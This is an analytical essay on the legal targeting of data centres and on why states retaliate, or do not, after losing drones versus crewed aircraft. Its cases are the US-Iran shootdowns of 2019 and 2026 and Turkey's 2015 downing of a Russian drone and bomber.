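In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published in Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt found that Iran's bombardment of the two Gulf states had started an armed conflict with each of them. They set aside whether Iran had any right to use force there and focused on whether the data centres were lawful targets.

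A data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Amazon's contract to supply cloud services to the Pentagon does not meet that test, because the particular building must serve military operations or be about to do so. Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that these buildings did. They thought American forces were unlikely to have used the buildings for their most sensitive work, since US rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military premises.

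Iranian state television said that the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy forces. But an attacker must establish a building's role before striking it, and treat it as civilian if in doubt. Training an AI model can make a data centre a target, though only while the work is relevant to current operations. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer, told The Intercept that a facility could qualify as a target if it was being used to train a language model for military operations.

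Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel regard the whole of such a building as a military target. The International Committee of the Red Cross would still require the attacker to weigh the damage to civilian servers. On either view, losing access to bank accounts counts as harm only if it leads to physical consequences such as severe hunger. An attack that disrupted millions of lives could therefore weigh little under these rules if it caused no deaths, injuries or damage to other civilian property.

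Whether Iran chose a lawful target does not determine who may respond. A state can comply with the rules on targets in a war it had no right to start, and the state it attacked still has the right of self-defence.

The Oil Platforms judgment offers the best guide to which state is the victim. One of the ships that the United States cited, the Texaco Caribbean, was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. The International Court of Justice held that, "whatever its ownership", an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. A data centre has no flag, but it stands on a state's territory, so by analogy Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain, not the United States, when it hit Amazon's buildings there.

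Those two governments could then respond in self-defence. The United States could use force on their behalf only if they declared themselves the victims of an armed attack and asked for help, as the Nicaragua judgment requires. Schmitt had applied the same rule to the June 2019 attacks on Norwegian and Japanese tankers, when neither country had asked the United States to act.

An American government could object that a state can suffer an armed attack outside its own territory, and Graham gives embassies and military bases as examples. Both belong to the state, so the argument would be stronger for a data centre that the Pentagon ran on an American base than for a commercial one in Dubai. American deaths would strengthen the claim politically, but perhaps less so in law. Graham notes that the United States has treated attacks with few casualties as armed attacks at least when the victims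 were officials or had other ties to the government, as when an ambassador and three other Americans died in Libya. Amazon's technicians would not obviously have such ties.

The question had little immediate effect in March 2026, because the United States was already at war with Iran. In peacetime, it could determine whether Washington has any legal case for using force. A host government that wanted to avoid war could choose not to ask for help. The company's home state would then lack the clearest legal ground for using force, however much the company had lost.

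## Two American drones shot down by Iran: no strike in 2019, airstrikes in 2026

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike. At the end of May 2026, when Trump was president again, Iran shot down another, and American fighter aircraft bombed Iranian radar and drone-control sites the same weekend. Neither shootdown hurt anyone, so a rule based only on a state's own deaths can't explain why the responses differed.

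### The shootdown of 20 June 2019

The aircraft was a Navy version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large, high-altitude surveillance drone. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said in posts reproduced by USIP that the drone took off from the United Arab Emirates at 12:14 a.m. and that Iran targeted it at 4:05 a.m. It was still the evening of 19 June in Washington.

This was at least the third attack on an American drone that month. On 6 June, Houthi rebels in Yemen shot down an MQ-9 Reaper, a smaller armed drone, and the US military concluded that Iran had helped them. A week later Iran fired at another Reaper, which was watching a damaged oil tanker. The missile missed by about a kilometre, according to Janes. The United States did not bomb Iran over either attack.

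The two governments disagreed about where the Global Hawk had been. Zarif published coordinates near Kouh-e Mobarak, on Iran's southern coast, and said that Iran had retrieved wreckage from its own waters. US Central Command put the drone about 34 kilometres from the nearest Iranian land. A country's airspace normally extends 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from its coast, so the American figure would put the drone well outside Iran's. The military news site TWZ thought the Pentagon's images supported the American version, and noted in *Here’s Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) that Iran had released nothing to show where it found the wreckage. The dispute does not seem to have driven Trump's decision to call off the strike. He wrote that the drone was in international waters in the same messages in which he explained that decision.

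Iran said it had spared a crewed aircraft. Amir Ali Hajizadeh commanded the aerospace force of the Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's military that fired the missile. He said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace, and that his men could have shot it down but did not. He said his purpose was to warn the Americans. A P-8 normally carries a crew of nine, according to MPR News' *Trump says he called off strike on Iran*, so the figure of 35 is doubtful. But an American defence official confirmed to the Washington Post that a P-8 had been flying in the area.

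If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, Iran chose the aircraft whose loss it thought the United States would tolerate more easily. Restraint over drones can encourage such choices, which is a moral hazard. He may instead have made up the choice afterwards to look moderate, but even then he expected his audience to see a clear difference between shooting down a drone and killing a crew.

### From the Oval Office to the cancelled strike

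Around midday on Thursday, Trump took questions beside the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. He said that Iran had made "a very big mistake" and that a person on board the drone would have made a "big, big difference". So he already had the absence of American deaths in mind several hours before the attack was due, while his advisers were still planning it.

In *'How Many People Will Be Killed?'*, Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann (2019) reconstructed the rest of the day for the Associated Press from interviews with more than a dozen legislators, aides and officials. In the afternoon Trump called congressional leaders to the White House and listened to them one by one. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned Trump that he could "bumble" into a war. Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, saw Trump struggling with the choice. When legislators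 asked how he would decide, Trump said, "My gut."

Senior military advisers had narrowed the options to strikes on radars and missile batteries at three sites. A Pentagon official told Newsweek that one target was the battery the United States believed had shot down the drone, although Iran said it had used a different type of missile. Destroying that battery would have roughly matched the loss in equipment, but soldiers operate a missile battery on site, whereas the drone had no one on board.

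At 7 p.m. in Washington, officials still expected the attack to go ahead. Crews on Navy ships in the region learned of the attack less than an hour before it was due, according to Newsweek. Trump later told NBC that his national security team came to him about 30 minutes beforehand for a final decision. He asked how many Iranians would die, and the team went to find out and came back with an estimate of about 150. He said he thought about it "for a second" and decided the strike was not proportionate.

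Trump said he stopped the attack with ten minutes to go, but he also told NBC that "nothing was green lighted until the very end". Both statements can be true only if the operation was ten minutes from launch, not ten minutes from the first bombs falling. In that case, he withheld a final approval that his staff expected him to give, rather than recalling bombers already on their way.

### The cyber operation and sanctions

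The United States instead carried out a cyber operation that reportedly targeted Iran's missile forces, as the airstrike would have done, but with far less risk of killing anyone. Without public figures for the damage, it is hard to say whether Iran suffered heavy losses or hardly any for shooting down the drone.

Trump also turned to sanctions. On Friday he tweeted that the United States had added more sanctions the night before, but the government had not confirmed this when TWZ published its article. On Saturday he promised "major additional Sanctions" for Monday. Pence described the new round as a response to both the drone shootdown and attacks on two tankers.

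Trump left open the possibility of carrying out the strike later, but the United States never did. He wrote on 22 June that he had never called the attack back and had only stopped it "from going forward at this time". John Bolton, his national security adviser, warned Iran not to mistake American "prudence and discretion for weakness".

### Other explanations for the cancellation

Shear and colleagues questioned the late arrival of the death estimate, which is odd because a president and his advisers usually discuss likely casualties early on. TWZ found it hard to believe that nobody had told Trump before, but added that he might have heard the figure earlier, asked again and changed his mind on the spot. That seems plausible, because an estimate is easier to pass over in an afternoon briefing than when someone is waiting for final approval.

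Bolton's memoir makes it more likely that the number did matter. *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, in The Nation, quotes passages in which Trump told his staff that there might be 150 Iranian casualties. "Too many body bags," he said, and he repeated that the strike was "not proportionate". Bolton had wanted the strike. He thought Trump's decision not to strike was the most irrational thing he had ever seen a president do, and he considered resigning, so he had little reason to invent a humane motive for it. His account shows that Trump gave the same explanation in private as in public, although Trump could have used a convenient reason with both audiences. Trump said the number came from a general, while Bolton wrote that Trump had heard it from someone he did not name.

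Mark Esper, who took over the Pentagon soon afterwards, seems to have believed that the estimate was important. According to Raw Story's *Pence and Pompeo described as 'Warhawks'*, Esper wrote in his memoir that he later put estimated civilian and military casualties at the bottom of each page describing possible targets. He did this after Trump's reversal in 2019, and perhaps because of it. He would have had less reason to do this if he thought the 150 deaths were only an excuse.

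Trump may also have doubted that Iran's leaders had ordered the shootdown. Speaking alongside Trudeau, he guessed that someone "loose and stupid" had done it, perhaps a general acting by mistake. Lemire and colleagues write that he had just come from a briefing and seemed to be repeating what he had heard there. Three days later, Pence said the administration was still "not convinced" that the order had come from the top. If a local commander had acted alone, a strike would have punished Iran's government for a decision it had not made, and might have united its factions.

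But the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, Hossein Salami, publicly embraced the shootdown as a "clear, decisive, firm and accurate message". The timing also weakens this explanation. Trump voiced his suspicion at midday, and preparations for the strike went on into the evening, so the suspicion could have caused the cancellation only if something strengthened it late in the day. According to unconfirmed reports, intelligence that some Iranian leaders were furious with the Guard did so. Without confirmation, the suspicion is better seen as one more reason for Trump to hesitate than as the reason he changed his mind.

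Disagreement among Trump's advisers explains less of his decision. He was growing frustrated with Bolton's push for a strike, and the television host Tucker Carlson was privately urging him to stay out of a war. But most of the pressure inside the government was for a strike. A senior official told reporters that there had been "complete unanimity" among the president's advisers and the Pentagon's leaders on how to respond. According to Bolton, Pompeo also tried to persuade Trump to go ahead after he changed his mind, and failed. The official may have exaggerated, but the main division seems to have been between Trump and his staff.

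Trump's wish to avoid a war is the rival explanation that fits best. On the day of the shootdown he reminded reporters that he had campaigned on getting out of "endless wars". Esper recalled having to point to Trump's own instruction, "No war with Iran", which Esper had written at the top of his charts, and warn that a strike would probably start one. Trump also ordered no strike on Iran after the attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq that September. The only thing this explanation does not explain well is why a president so set on avoiding war let the plan get within minutes of launch.

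### No American deaths and 150 expected Iranian deaths

Trump knew by midday that no American had died, but the plan to strike was still in place that evening, so the absence of American deaths did not stop it on its own. By his account, he learned that evening how many Iranians were expected to die, and that estimate may have been the deciding factor.

American deaths are still relevant. Trump weighed the expected deaths of 150 Iranians against the loss of "an unmanned drone", and he might have accepted the same number of deaths if Iran had killed the crew of the P-8. His remark about a "big, big difference" suggests this, although he did not say that he would have ordered a strike. June 2019 fits the earlier example, in which a state that has lost only a drone does not launch a strike expected to kill 150 people.

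If the death toll had been Trump's only objection, a less deadly strike should have been acceptable to him. The military had drawn up several options and could presumably have found a radar or launcher with few people nearby, yet he ordered no strike in the days that followed. He probably had another objection, most likely the risk of a wider war. The two objections are closely linked, because TWZ argued that since the United States had lost nobody, a strike that killed Iranians would look like an escalation and very probably provoke Iran to respond in kind. Trump may have cared about the 150 people themselves or about how Iran would respond to their deaths, and his statements fit both.

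### American drone losses in the 2026 war

By May 2026 the United States and Iran had been at war for three months. The United States and Israel began the war with strikes on 28 February. The three countries agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, which Trump extended indefinitely two weeks later, but fighting continued at a lower level. Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *Iran War Update*, a regular bulletin from the Washington think tank JINSA, counted at least 327 Iranian missiles and drones launched between the ceasefire and 1 June. American forces blockading Iranian ports had disabled or turned back at least 123 ships. Iran was restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Only 36 ships passed through in a week, compared with more than 130 a day before the war.

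The United States had lost nearly 30 Reapers by late May, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Hits Iranian Boats, Missile Sites; Iran Claims Drone Shootdown*. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *Is The U.S. Flying MQ-1 Predator Drones Again?*, report that the Air Force had 135 Reapers left in mid-May, down from 165 at the start of the budget year, and that one of its generals told Congress he was concerned. Many of these losses came during open fighting, when the United States was bombing Iran anyway, so it makes little sense to ask whether it retaliated for each one.

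On 25 May, according to American officials, US forces sank two Revolutionary Guard boats that were laying mines. Iran then fired missiles at American aircraft, and the United States attacked missile launchers near the port of Bandar Abbas. The Guard said that it had shot down a Reaper drone in Iranian airspace and fired at an F-35 fighter and a second drone. Iranian media showed what they said was the Reaper's wreckage. The Guard also said that the American attacks had killed four of its sailors.

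CENTCOM did not comment on the Reaper. It described its strikes that day as self-defence, without linking any of them to the loss of a drone. If Iran's claim was true, the United States did not acknowledge the loss, as with many of its drone losses in the Cold War. The case is not a clear example of restraint, though, because American aircraft bombed missile launchers after Iran had fired. Someone could list it as a reprisal by looking only at what the United States did, but not by relying on official explanations.

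Four days later, on 29 May, Kuwaiti defences intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile over Ali Al Salem air base. The falling debris slightly injured about five Americans, including contractors and military personnel, destroyed one Reaper on the ground and seriously damaged at least one more. Each Reaper costs about 30 million dollars. *Americans hurt in Kuwait as Trump sends mixed signals on war* (Sullivan, Jamrisko and Doyle, 2026) attributes this account to an unnamed source, and CENTCOM did not immediately respond to the reporters' questions. The missile was part of an exchange of attacks. The day before, Iran had said it was attacking an American air base in retaliation for US strikes on an Iranian drone operation, according to *Americans injured in Iranian attack on Kuwait air base* (Dawn, 2026).

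### The strikes on Goruk and Qeshm

The United States did acknowledge the next loss. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026) announced on 31 May that Iran had shot down an MQ-1 drone over international waters and that American fighters had "swiftly responded" with strikes on 30 and 31 May. They hit radar and drone-control sites at Goruk, on the Iranian coast, and on Qeshm, an island in the strait. CENTCOM said the strikes destroyed air defences, a ground control station and two attack drones that threatened shipping, and that no American service members were harmed. In 2019, CENTCOM had said that the missile that brought down the Global Hawk also came from near Goruk.

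The exact model of the drone Iran shot down is not publicly known. The best-known MQ-1 is the Predator, which the Air Force retired in 2018. Trevithick and Altman think the drone was more likely an Army Gray Eagle, a related model that is still in service. CENTCOM declined to identify the model.

The two sides again disagreed about where the drone was. The Revolutionary Guard said it had been over Iranian territorial waters, according to The New Region's *CENTCOM strikes Iranian radar sites allegedly used for drones* (2026). The timing is also unclear, because Iranian state media reported the shootdown on Sunday but the American strikes began on Saturday. Iran may have waited to announce it, or the first strikes may have been a response to something else, with the drone added as another reason afterwards.

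CENTCOM's wording allows for that, since it said it was responding to "aggressive Iranian actions that included" the shootdown and did not name the others. The missile that injured Americans in Kuwait the day before is an obvious candidate. The strikes are therefore good evidence that the United States was willing to cite a lost drone as a reason for bombing, but weaker evidence that it would have bombed for the drone alone.

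There is no confirmed report of Iranian deaths. METIS's *UAV event in Iran, Islamic Republic of on Sun 31st May 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of security incidents, lists the casualties on Qeshm as unknown. The Guard complained that the Americans had hit a communications tower at Sirik, but its statement, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and Iran launch dueling ‘self-defense strikes’ in latest military action*, mentions no deaths. The Guard had announced the deaths of four sailors less than a week earlier, so it might have been expected to announce any deaths from these strikes too. The lack of an announcement makes a large death toll unlikely, but it is weak evidence that nobody died.

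Iran responded overnight into 1 June by launching two ballistic missiles at bases in Kuwait that housed American troops. Gambrell (2026) reports in *U.S. bombs Iranian military sites and downs missiles Tehran fired at troops* that US forces shot both down and no Americans were hurt. The Guard nevertheless said it had destroyed its targets at the base from which the American attack had come. If the American strikes killed no one, Iran also used lethal force in response to damage to equipment, and aimed it at bases with people in them.

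### What differed between 2019 and 2026

| | June 2019 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft lost | RQ-4 Global Hawk, worth about 130 million dollars | An MQ-1, probably a Gray Eagle |
| American deaths | None | None |
| Americans injured | None in the shootdown | None in the shootdown, about five in Kuwait the day before the strikes began |
| Relations with Iran | Sanctions and threats, but no open war | A war under a contested ceasefire, with a US blockade |
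| Targets, planned or struck | Three radar and missile sites | Radars, air defences, a drone-control station and two attack drones |
| Expected Iranian deaths | About 150 | Not public |
| American response | Cyber operation and sanctions | Airstrikes on two days |

The price of the aircraft cannot explain the difference, because the United States used force over the loss of the MQ-1, which was almost certainly much cheaper than the Global Hawk.

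The war is a better explanation. In June 2019 an airstrike might have started a war that Trump did not want. By May 2026 he had already started one, and American and Iranian forces were exchanging fire every few days, so one more strike on a radar site added less risk. C in the earlier inequality was therefore lower, but not negligible, because negotiators were trying to extend the ceasefire and any attack could have upset the talks. On Saturday, the first day of the strikes, Trump said he was "in no hurry" to make a deal, the same phrase he had used in 2019 to explain why he was not bombing Iran.

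The United States also had more to gain from the strikes in 2026. In 2019 the shootdown was over, and little public evidence suggested that Iran was about to attack again. In 2026 Iran was using radars and control stations on that coast to direct drones at ships. CENTCOM kept attacking such sites in the following days without mentioning the loss of any American aircraft. News On AIR's *US strikes Iranian military facility after missiles fired toward Kuwait and Bahrain* (2026) reports a strike on another control station on Qeshm after Iran fired missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain. On 5 June American forces shot down four attack drones heading for the strait and then hit radars at Goruk and again on Qeshm, which CENTCOM (2026) described as a defence against further attacks on shipping. The United States evidently had reasons to bomb these sites whether or not it had just lost a drone. The loss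 of the MQ-1 may have determined when the United States struck, or only how it explained the strikes.

The forecast death toll for the 2026 strikes may have been low enough to meet the objection Trump raised in 2019, but this is only a reasonable guess unless that forecast becomes public. The choice of targets does not show that few deaths were expected, because air defences and control stations have crews. The 2019 targets were also radars and missile batteries, and the military expected 150 deaths there.

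Accumulated losses, Lin-Greenberg's exception to restraint over drones, could also have contributed to the decision to strike, since the Air Force was openly worried about its supply of Reapers. But the United States kept quiet about the Reaper that Iran claimed on 25 May and the two hit in Kuwait, then publicised the loss of an MQ-1. If the shrinking Reaper fleet had been the main concern, officials would probably have cited the Reapers among their reasons for the strikes. They may have preferred to cite an attack over international waters, where the American case looked stronger, or Iran's announcement may have made the loss of the MQ-1 hard to ignore.

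Trump may have decided differently in 2026, or he may not have made the decision at all. By then he was seven years older, had different advisers and had ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. In 2019 he made the choice personally, at the last minute, after being given an estimate of how many people the strikes would kill. CENTCOM's announcement of the 2026 strikes does not mention him, and in a war commanders often have authority to return fire without asking the president. If they had it that weekend, the comparison is between a president's decision and a routine military response.

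The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much each difference contributed, but they can test an absolute rule. The Apache case was consistent with the claim that states use force only if people were aboard the aircraft they lost. Nobody was aboard the MQ-1, so that claim holds only if the shootdown was not a real cause of the strikes. CENTCOM's vague wording permits this reading but does not support it. The evidence easily fits the weaker claim that a state is less likely to use force after losing a drone, since many drones were lost in this war and the United States publicly responded to few of those losses.

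The Apache helicopter that went down on 9 June, Gulf time, is a closer comparison for the MQ-1 than the Global Hawk is, because it was lost only about nine days later in the same war. Trump said that the United States "must" respond, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after Apache helicopter is downed* (2026). The reprisal hit much the same kinds of target as the strikes after the loss of the drone. CENTCOM specified in *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026) that the commander in chief had ordered it. So the presence of a crew may have moved the decision up to the president without changing the type of response much. It is unclear whether the second round was larger, since CENTCOM did not say how many sites it hit either time. Iran replied on a larger scale. It fired at least four ballistic missiles and several drones, and said that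 it had targeted bases in Jordan and Kuwait, according to Axios' *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after helicopter downing* (2026).

Iran also treated the two aircraft differently. It announced that it had shot down the MQ-1 and released a video. Stewart and colleagues report that after the Apache went down, Iran's foreign minister spoke vaguely of accidents and crossfire, and state media quoted a military source who denied any offensive air operation in the strait. The loss of the helicopter may have been an accident, or Iran may have thought it safer to claim to have shot down a drone than an aircraft with two people in it.

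## Turkey and Russia in 2015: a drone in October, a crewed bomber in November

Two Russians died after Turkey shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber on 24 November 2015, although some accounts of restraint treat the incident as bloodless. Syrian rebels shot the pilot, Oleg Peshkov, after he ejected, and a marine, Alexander Pozynich, died when rebels fired on a helicopter sent to rescue the crew. The bomber's navigator, Konstantin Murakhtin, survived, although Yetkin writes in *Story of secret diplomacy that ended Russia-Turkey jet crisis* that two air force pilots died. Russia did not attack Turkey in reply, so this is a case of restraint despite deaths.

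Thirty-nine days earlier, Turkey had shot down a drone, probably Russian, on the same border, and Moscow took no visible action. Countries rarely shoot down two aircraft in the same place so close together, and Lin-Greenberg opens both his dissertation and his 2022 article with these two cases.

### The drone in October

Russia began bombing opponents of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, on 30 September 2015. Turkey supported some of those opponents. On 3 October a Russian fighter crossed into Turkish airspace and left after two Turkish F-16s intercepted it. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Violation of Turkish Airspace* (2015) records that Turkey protested strongly to the Russian ambassador and warned that Russia would be responsible for any "undesired incident" if there was another violation.

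After Syria shot down one of its jets in 2012, Turkey adopted a strict policy of treating anything military that approached from Syria as a threat. It had since shot down a Syrian helicopter, a jet and a drone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish jets shot down drone near Syrian border*.

On 16 October Turkish jets shot down a drone that the Turkish military said had stayed on course after three warnings. A Turkish broadcaster reported that it was 3 kilometres inside Turkey. An American official said it was Russian, but Moscow "staunchly rejected the claim", according to AP's *Turkish jets shoot down drone at its border with Syria* (2015). Russia's defence ministry said all its planes had returned to base and its drones were operating as planned.

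Defense One's *Did NATO Forces Just Down a Russian Drone Over Turkey?* (2015) compared photographs of the wreckage with an Orlan-10, a small Russian surveillance drone launched from a catapult. A Ukrainian battalion commander who knew Russian drones thought the wreckage looked Russian, though he had seen only pictures from the internet.

The Turkish government made it easy for Russia to deny owning the drone. Ahmet Davutoğlu, the prime minister, said that the drone was Russian-made but that Russia had told Turkey "in a friendly manner" that it belonged to someone else. He suggested the Syrian government or a Kurdish militia as possible owners, NDTV reported. Moscow had lost nothing and had no reason to retaliate if it was telling the truth. If the drone was Russian, Moscow had disowned it, as Washington had often done in the Cold War.

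The day after Turkey shot down the drone, Davutoğlu told a rally, "If it was a plane we'd do the same," according to UNIAN's *Turkey would shoot down planes violating its air space*.

### The bomber and the two deaths

On the morning of 24 November, two Su-24 bombers approached the southern tip of Turkey's Hatay province. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release on Violation of the Turkish Airspace*, radar operators warned them ten times in five minutes on an emergency channel. Both then flew through Turkish airspace for 17 seconds. One left, and Turkish fighters shot down the other. Putin said that the bomber had been over Syria, a kilometre from the border, and had not threatened Turkey. The United States supported the Turkish account of the flight path.

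Both crew members ejected. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that militants killed Peshkov from the ground after he ejected, but Russia's ambassador to France said that ground fire wounded him and jihadists killed him after he landed, according to The Moscow Times (2015). Russian and Syrian special forces rescued Murakhtin in a 12-hour operation. Pozynich was with the rescue team in one of two helicopters. Gunfire forced his helicopter down, and a Russian general quoted in TASS's *Contracted marine killed during Su-24 pilots search and rescue operation* said mortar fire later destroyed it.

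The Turkish missile itself killed nobody. A third party killed both men, so on a narrow reading the Turkish attack caused no Russian deaths. The Investigative Committee of Russia, which handles serious crimes, took that approach. It treated the deaths as murders by members of illegal armed groups and eventually charged 14 of them. Putin blamed Turkey anyway. *Putin to Turkey on Warplane* (Hobson, 2015) reported that in his annual address on 3 December he spoke of people who "kill our people" and expect to escape with minor sanctions. Attributing the deaths to Turkey seems more sensible, because neither man would have been in danger if Turkey had not fired, and anyone who shoots down a crewed aircraft over a battlefield can foresee that the crew may die.

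### How Russia responded

Putin called the shootdown a "stab in the back" by "accomplices of terrorism" the same day, according to DW's *Russia responds to Turkish 'stab in the back'* (2015). Russia suspended military contacts with Turkey and announced that a warship would go to the Syrian coast, according to Tempo's *Russia says One Pilot, Rescuer Killed in Downing of Fighter Jet* (2015). The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cancelled a trip to Ankara, but within days he seemed to rule out military action against Turkey.

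Russia's next steps made it riskier for Turkey to shoot down another plane. Russia moved the S-400, a long-range air defence system, to its base in Latakia province and armed its bombers with air-to-air missiles. It was also reportedly preparing to send up to twelve more fighters as escorts, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Security Update* (2015). The warship's missiles could reach large parts of Turkish airspace. Russia fired none of these weapons at Turkish aircraft, but Yetkin writes that the Russian presence blocked Turkish operations in the area against Islamic State and the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

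Russia used force inside Syria, so the common description of its response as "non-military" is true only within Turkey. *Now that Turkey Shot Down a Russian Bomber* (Lin-Greenberg, 2015) described a wave of airstrikes near the crash site, where Turkmen rebels armed and trained by Turkey were fighting Assad. Russia also reportedly hit a Turkish convoy near the border. Lin-Greenberg called it an aid convoy, while Russian sources speculated that it was carrying weapons.

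It is unclear how much of this bombing was retaliation. Russia had been attacking the same area before the shootdown, and Turkey had warned it days earlier to leave the Turkmen alone, so some of the strikes would surely have happened anyway. In an article written three days after the shootdown, Lin-Greenberg predicted that Russia would "continue and step up" attacks on groups backed by Turkey, which fits both a continuing campaign and retaliation. In his dissertation, he describes the strikes more simply as a response to the loss of the jet.

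Russia imposed sanctions four days after the shootdown. The decree's title refers to national security and the protection of Russian citizens from crime, according to Interfax's *Putin signs decree on sanctions against Turkey* (2015). Russia banned or restricted certain Turkish goods. It also stopped charter flights and the sale of package holidays, ended visa-free travel and tightened checks on Turkish lorries, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Employers could not extend the contracts of Turks working in Russia beyond the new year. The measures would apply until Russia cancelled them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Russia Imposes Economic Sanctions Against Turkey* (2015).

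bne IntelliNews' *Terrorism, bread and babies in Russia's sights for 2016, Putin tells nation* put the food trade affected at 765 million dollars. That is about 13 percent of the 5.9 billion dollars of goods that Turkey had sold to Russia in 2014. The full cost was higher because Turkey lost Russian tourists and its construction and retail companies in Russia ran into serious trouble. But bombings by Islamic State and the PKK were driving tourists away at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of that loss Russia caused.

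In *Russia Sanctions on Turkey*, Nephew (2015), a former State Department sanctions official, called the package a climb-down, pointing out that it left the core of the trade alone and that Russia had announced no end to joint energy projects. Putin promised that more would follow and said Russia would not lift the restrictions until Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, apologised.

Erdoğan refused to apologise, telling CNN International that those who had violated Turkish airspace should be the ones to do so. His first public remarks had been regretful, according to a column in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, but he hardened as Russian statements grew harsher.

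### Why Russia did not strike Turkey

Russia most likely did not attack Turkey itself because Turkey belongs to NATO, whose members promise to defend one another's territory. Turkey called an extraordinary NATO meeting for the same evening. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* says that the allies reaffirmed their "strong solidarity". Nephew and Lin-Greenberg both thought that Moscow wanted to avoid a confrontation with the alliance. The targets Russia chose fit this view, because NATO had not promised to defend Turkmen rebels in Syria.

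Turkey's NATO membership cannot explain why Russia responded more strongly in November than in October, since Turkey was a member both times. It also may not have been the only thing holding Russia back. Lin-Greenberg noted that states had seldom used force in response to the downing of an aircraft, even when people died.

Trade explains the sanctions better than it explains why Russia did not strike Turkey. Russia sold Turkey $25.2 billion of goods in 2014, more than four times what it bought. Oil prices had collapsed, Western sanctions were hurting, and Russia was short of foreign currency. Nephew argued that Moscow had every reason to punish Turkey but could not afford to. A ban on tomatoes cost Russia much less than cancelling energy projects would have. An attack on Turkey would have put the same income at risk, so trade may have added to the case against one. But Russia would have had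 good reason to fear a war with NATO even if it had sold Turkey nothing.

Russia was in Syria to keep Assad in power, and fighting Turkey would have been a large distraction from that. It also needed its bombers to be able to fly near the Turkish border. Better air defences and fighter escorts protected them directly, whereas bombing a Turkish airfield would probably have put them in more danger. Russia could also punish Turkey's allies in Syria by using aircraft already in the area to strike targets it already wanted to hit.

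Those allies included the people who had killed Peshkov and Pozynich. If Moscow wanted revenge on the killers, it had to look for them in the hills of Latakia, not in Turkey. Putin might have found it harder to spare Turkish forces if Turkish soldiers had shot a Russian pilot in his parachute. But he did not try to excuse Turkey's government on the grounds that its allies, not its soldiers, had killed the two men, so that fact probably affected where Russia bombed more than whether he held Turkey responsible.

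There is little evidence for a final possibility, that Putin's control of Russian media let him ignore public anger. Angry crowds had gathered at the Turkish embassy in Moscow, and Lin-Greenberg thought that Putin was under domestic pressure to act. Putin did not try to calm the anger. The widows of both dead men were in the hall for his speech on 3 December, which was broadcast on national television. Kolesnikov (2015), in *Putin's Theater*, interpreted the annual addresses as signals to the Russian elite, and this one as presenting a nation under siege. Putin is unlikely to have staged the speech this way if he wanted people to forget the deaths. Media control may have helped him later, because a government that dominates television can promise that an enemy will "regret it" and then settle for less without much public challenge.

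### How far the two incidents compare

The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) called the two shootdowns "a grim A-B test", a trial that compares two versions of something to see what difference a single change makes. Much was the same in both cases, including the leaders, the war, the border and the rules Turkey applied there. Davutoğlu had said that a plane would get the same treatment as the drone.

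The two incidents differed in more than the presence of a crew. A small catapult-launched drone is worth much less than a bomber, and Russia might have ignored the first loss for that reason. In November, Turkish fighters also showed that they would attack the aircraft on which Russia's campaign depended, which would have called for some response even if both crewmen had come home unhurt. If the drone was Russian, the bomber was the second loss, and Moscow may have been less patient by then. Russia could also deny owning the drone, but it could not deny owning the bomber once a pilot was dead and rebels had filmed his body.

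This comparison also cannot separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the deaths. Russia's general staff announced both deaths on the day of the shootdown, so Moscow was never responding to the loss of a crewed aircraft whose crew might all be alive. A rule based on deaths and one based on people being aboard both predict a stronger response in November.

The two cases suggest a difference in how strongly Russia responded. In October it took no visible action. In November it used almost every step on the scale of responses, from protest and sanctions to a show of force and airstrikes, but it kept the airstrikes away from Turkey. This fits remote-controlled restraint, since Lin-Greenberg does not predict that killing a crew starts a war.

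A stricter rule, that any death brings a military response, fails here if "response" means force against the state that fired the missile. It holds only if bombing that state's Syrian partners counts, and Russia was already bombing them. Like the imaginary government in the earlier worked example, Russia seems to have had different thresholds for different targets. Two deaths were enough, or nearly enough, for heavier strikes on rebels who could do little to hurt it, but not for a strike on a NATO member. It is unclear from this case how many deaths would have led Russia to strike one.

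### Erdoğan's letter

In *Turkish-Russian War of Words Goes Beyond Downed Plane* (December 2015), Trenin thought that relations between the two countries were unlikely to recover while Putin and Erdoğan remained in power, but relations began to recover about six months later.

Yetkin reconstructed the negotiations from unnamed diplomatic and security sources. In late April 2016 Turkey's top general, Hulusi Akar, told Erdoğan about a businessman, Cavit Çağlar, who knew the president of the Russian republic of Dagestan and could reach Putin's adviser Yuri Ushakov through him. The two sides edited a letter through May and early June. Erdoğan wanted to restore good relations but would not sign anything containing the words "apology" or "compensation".

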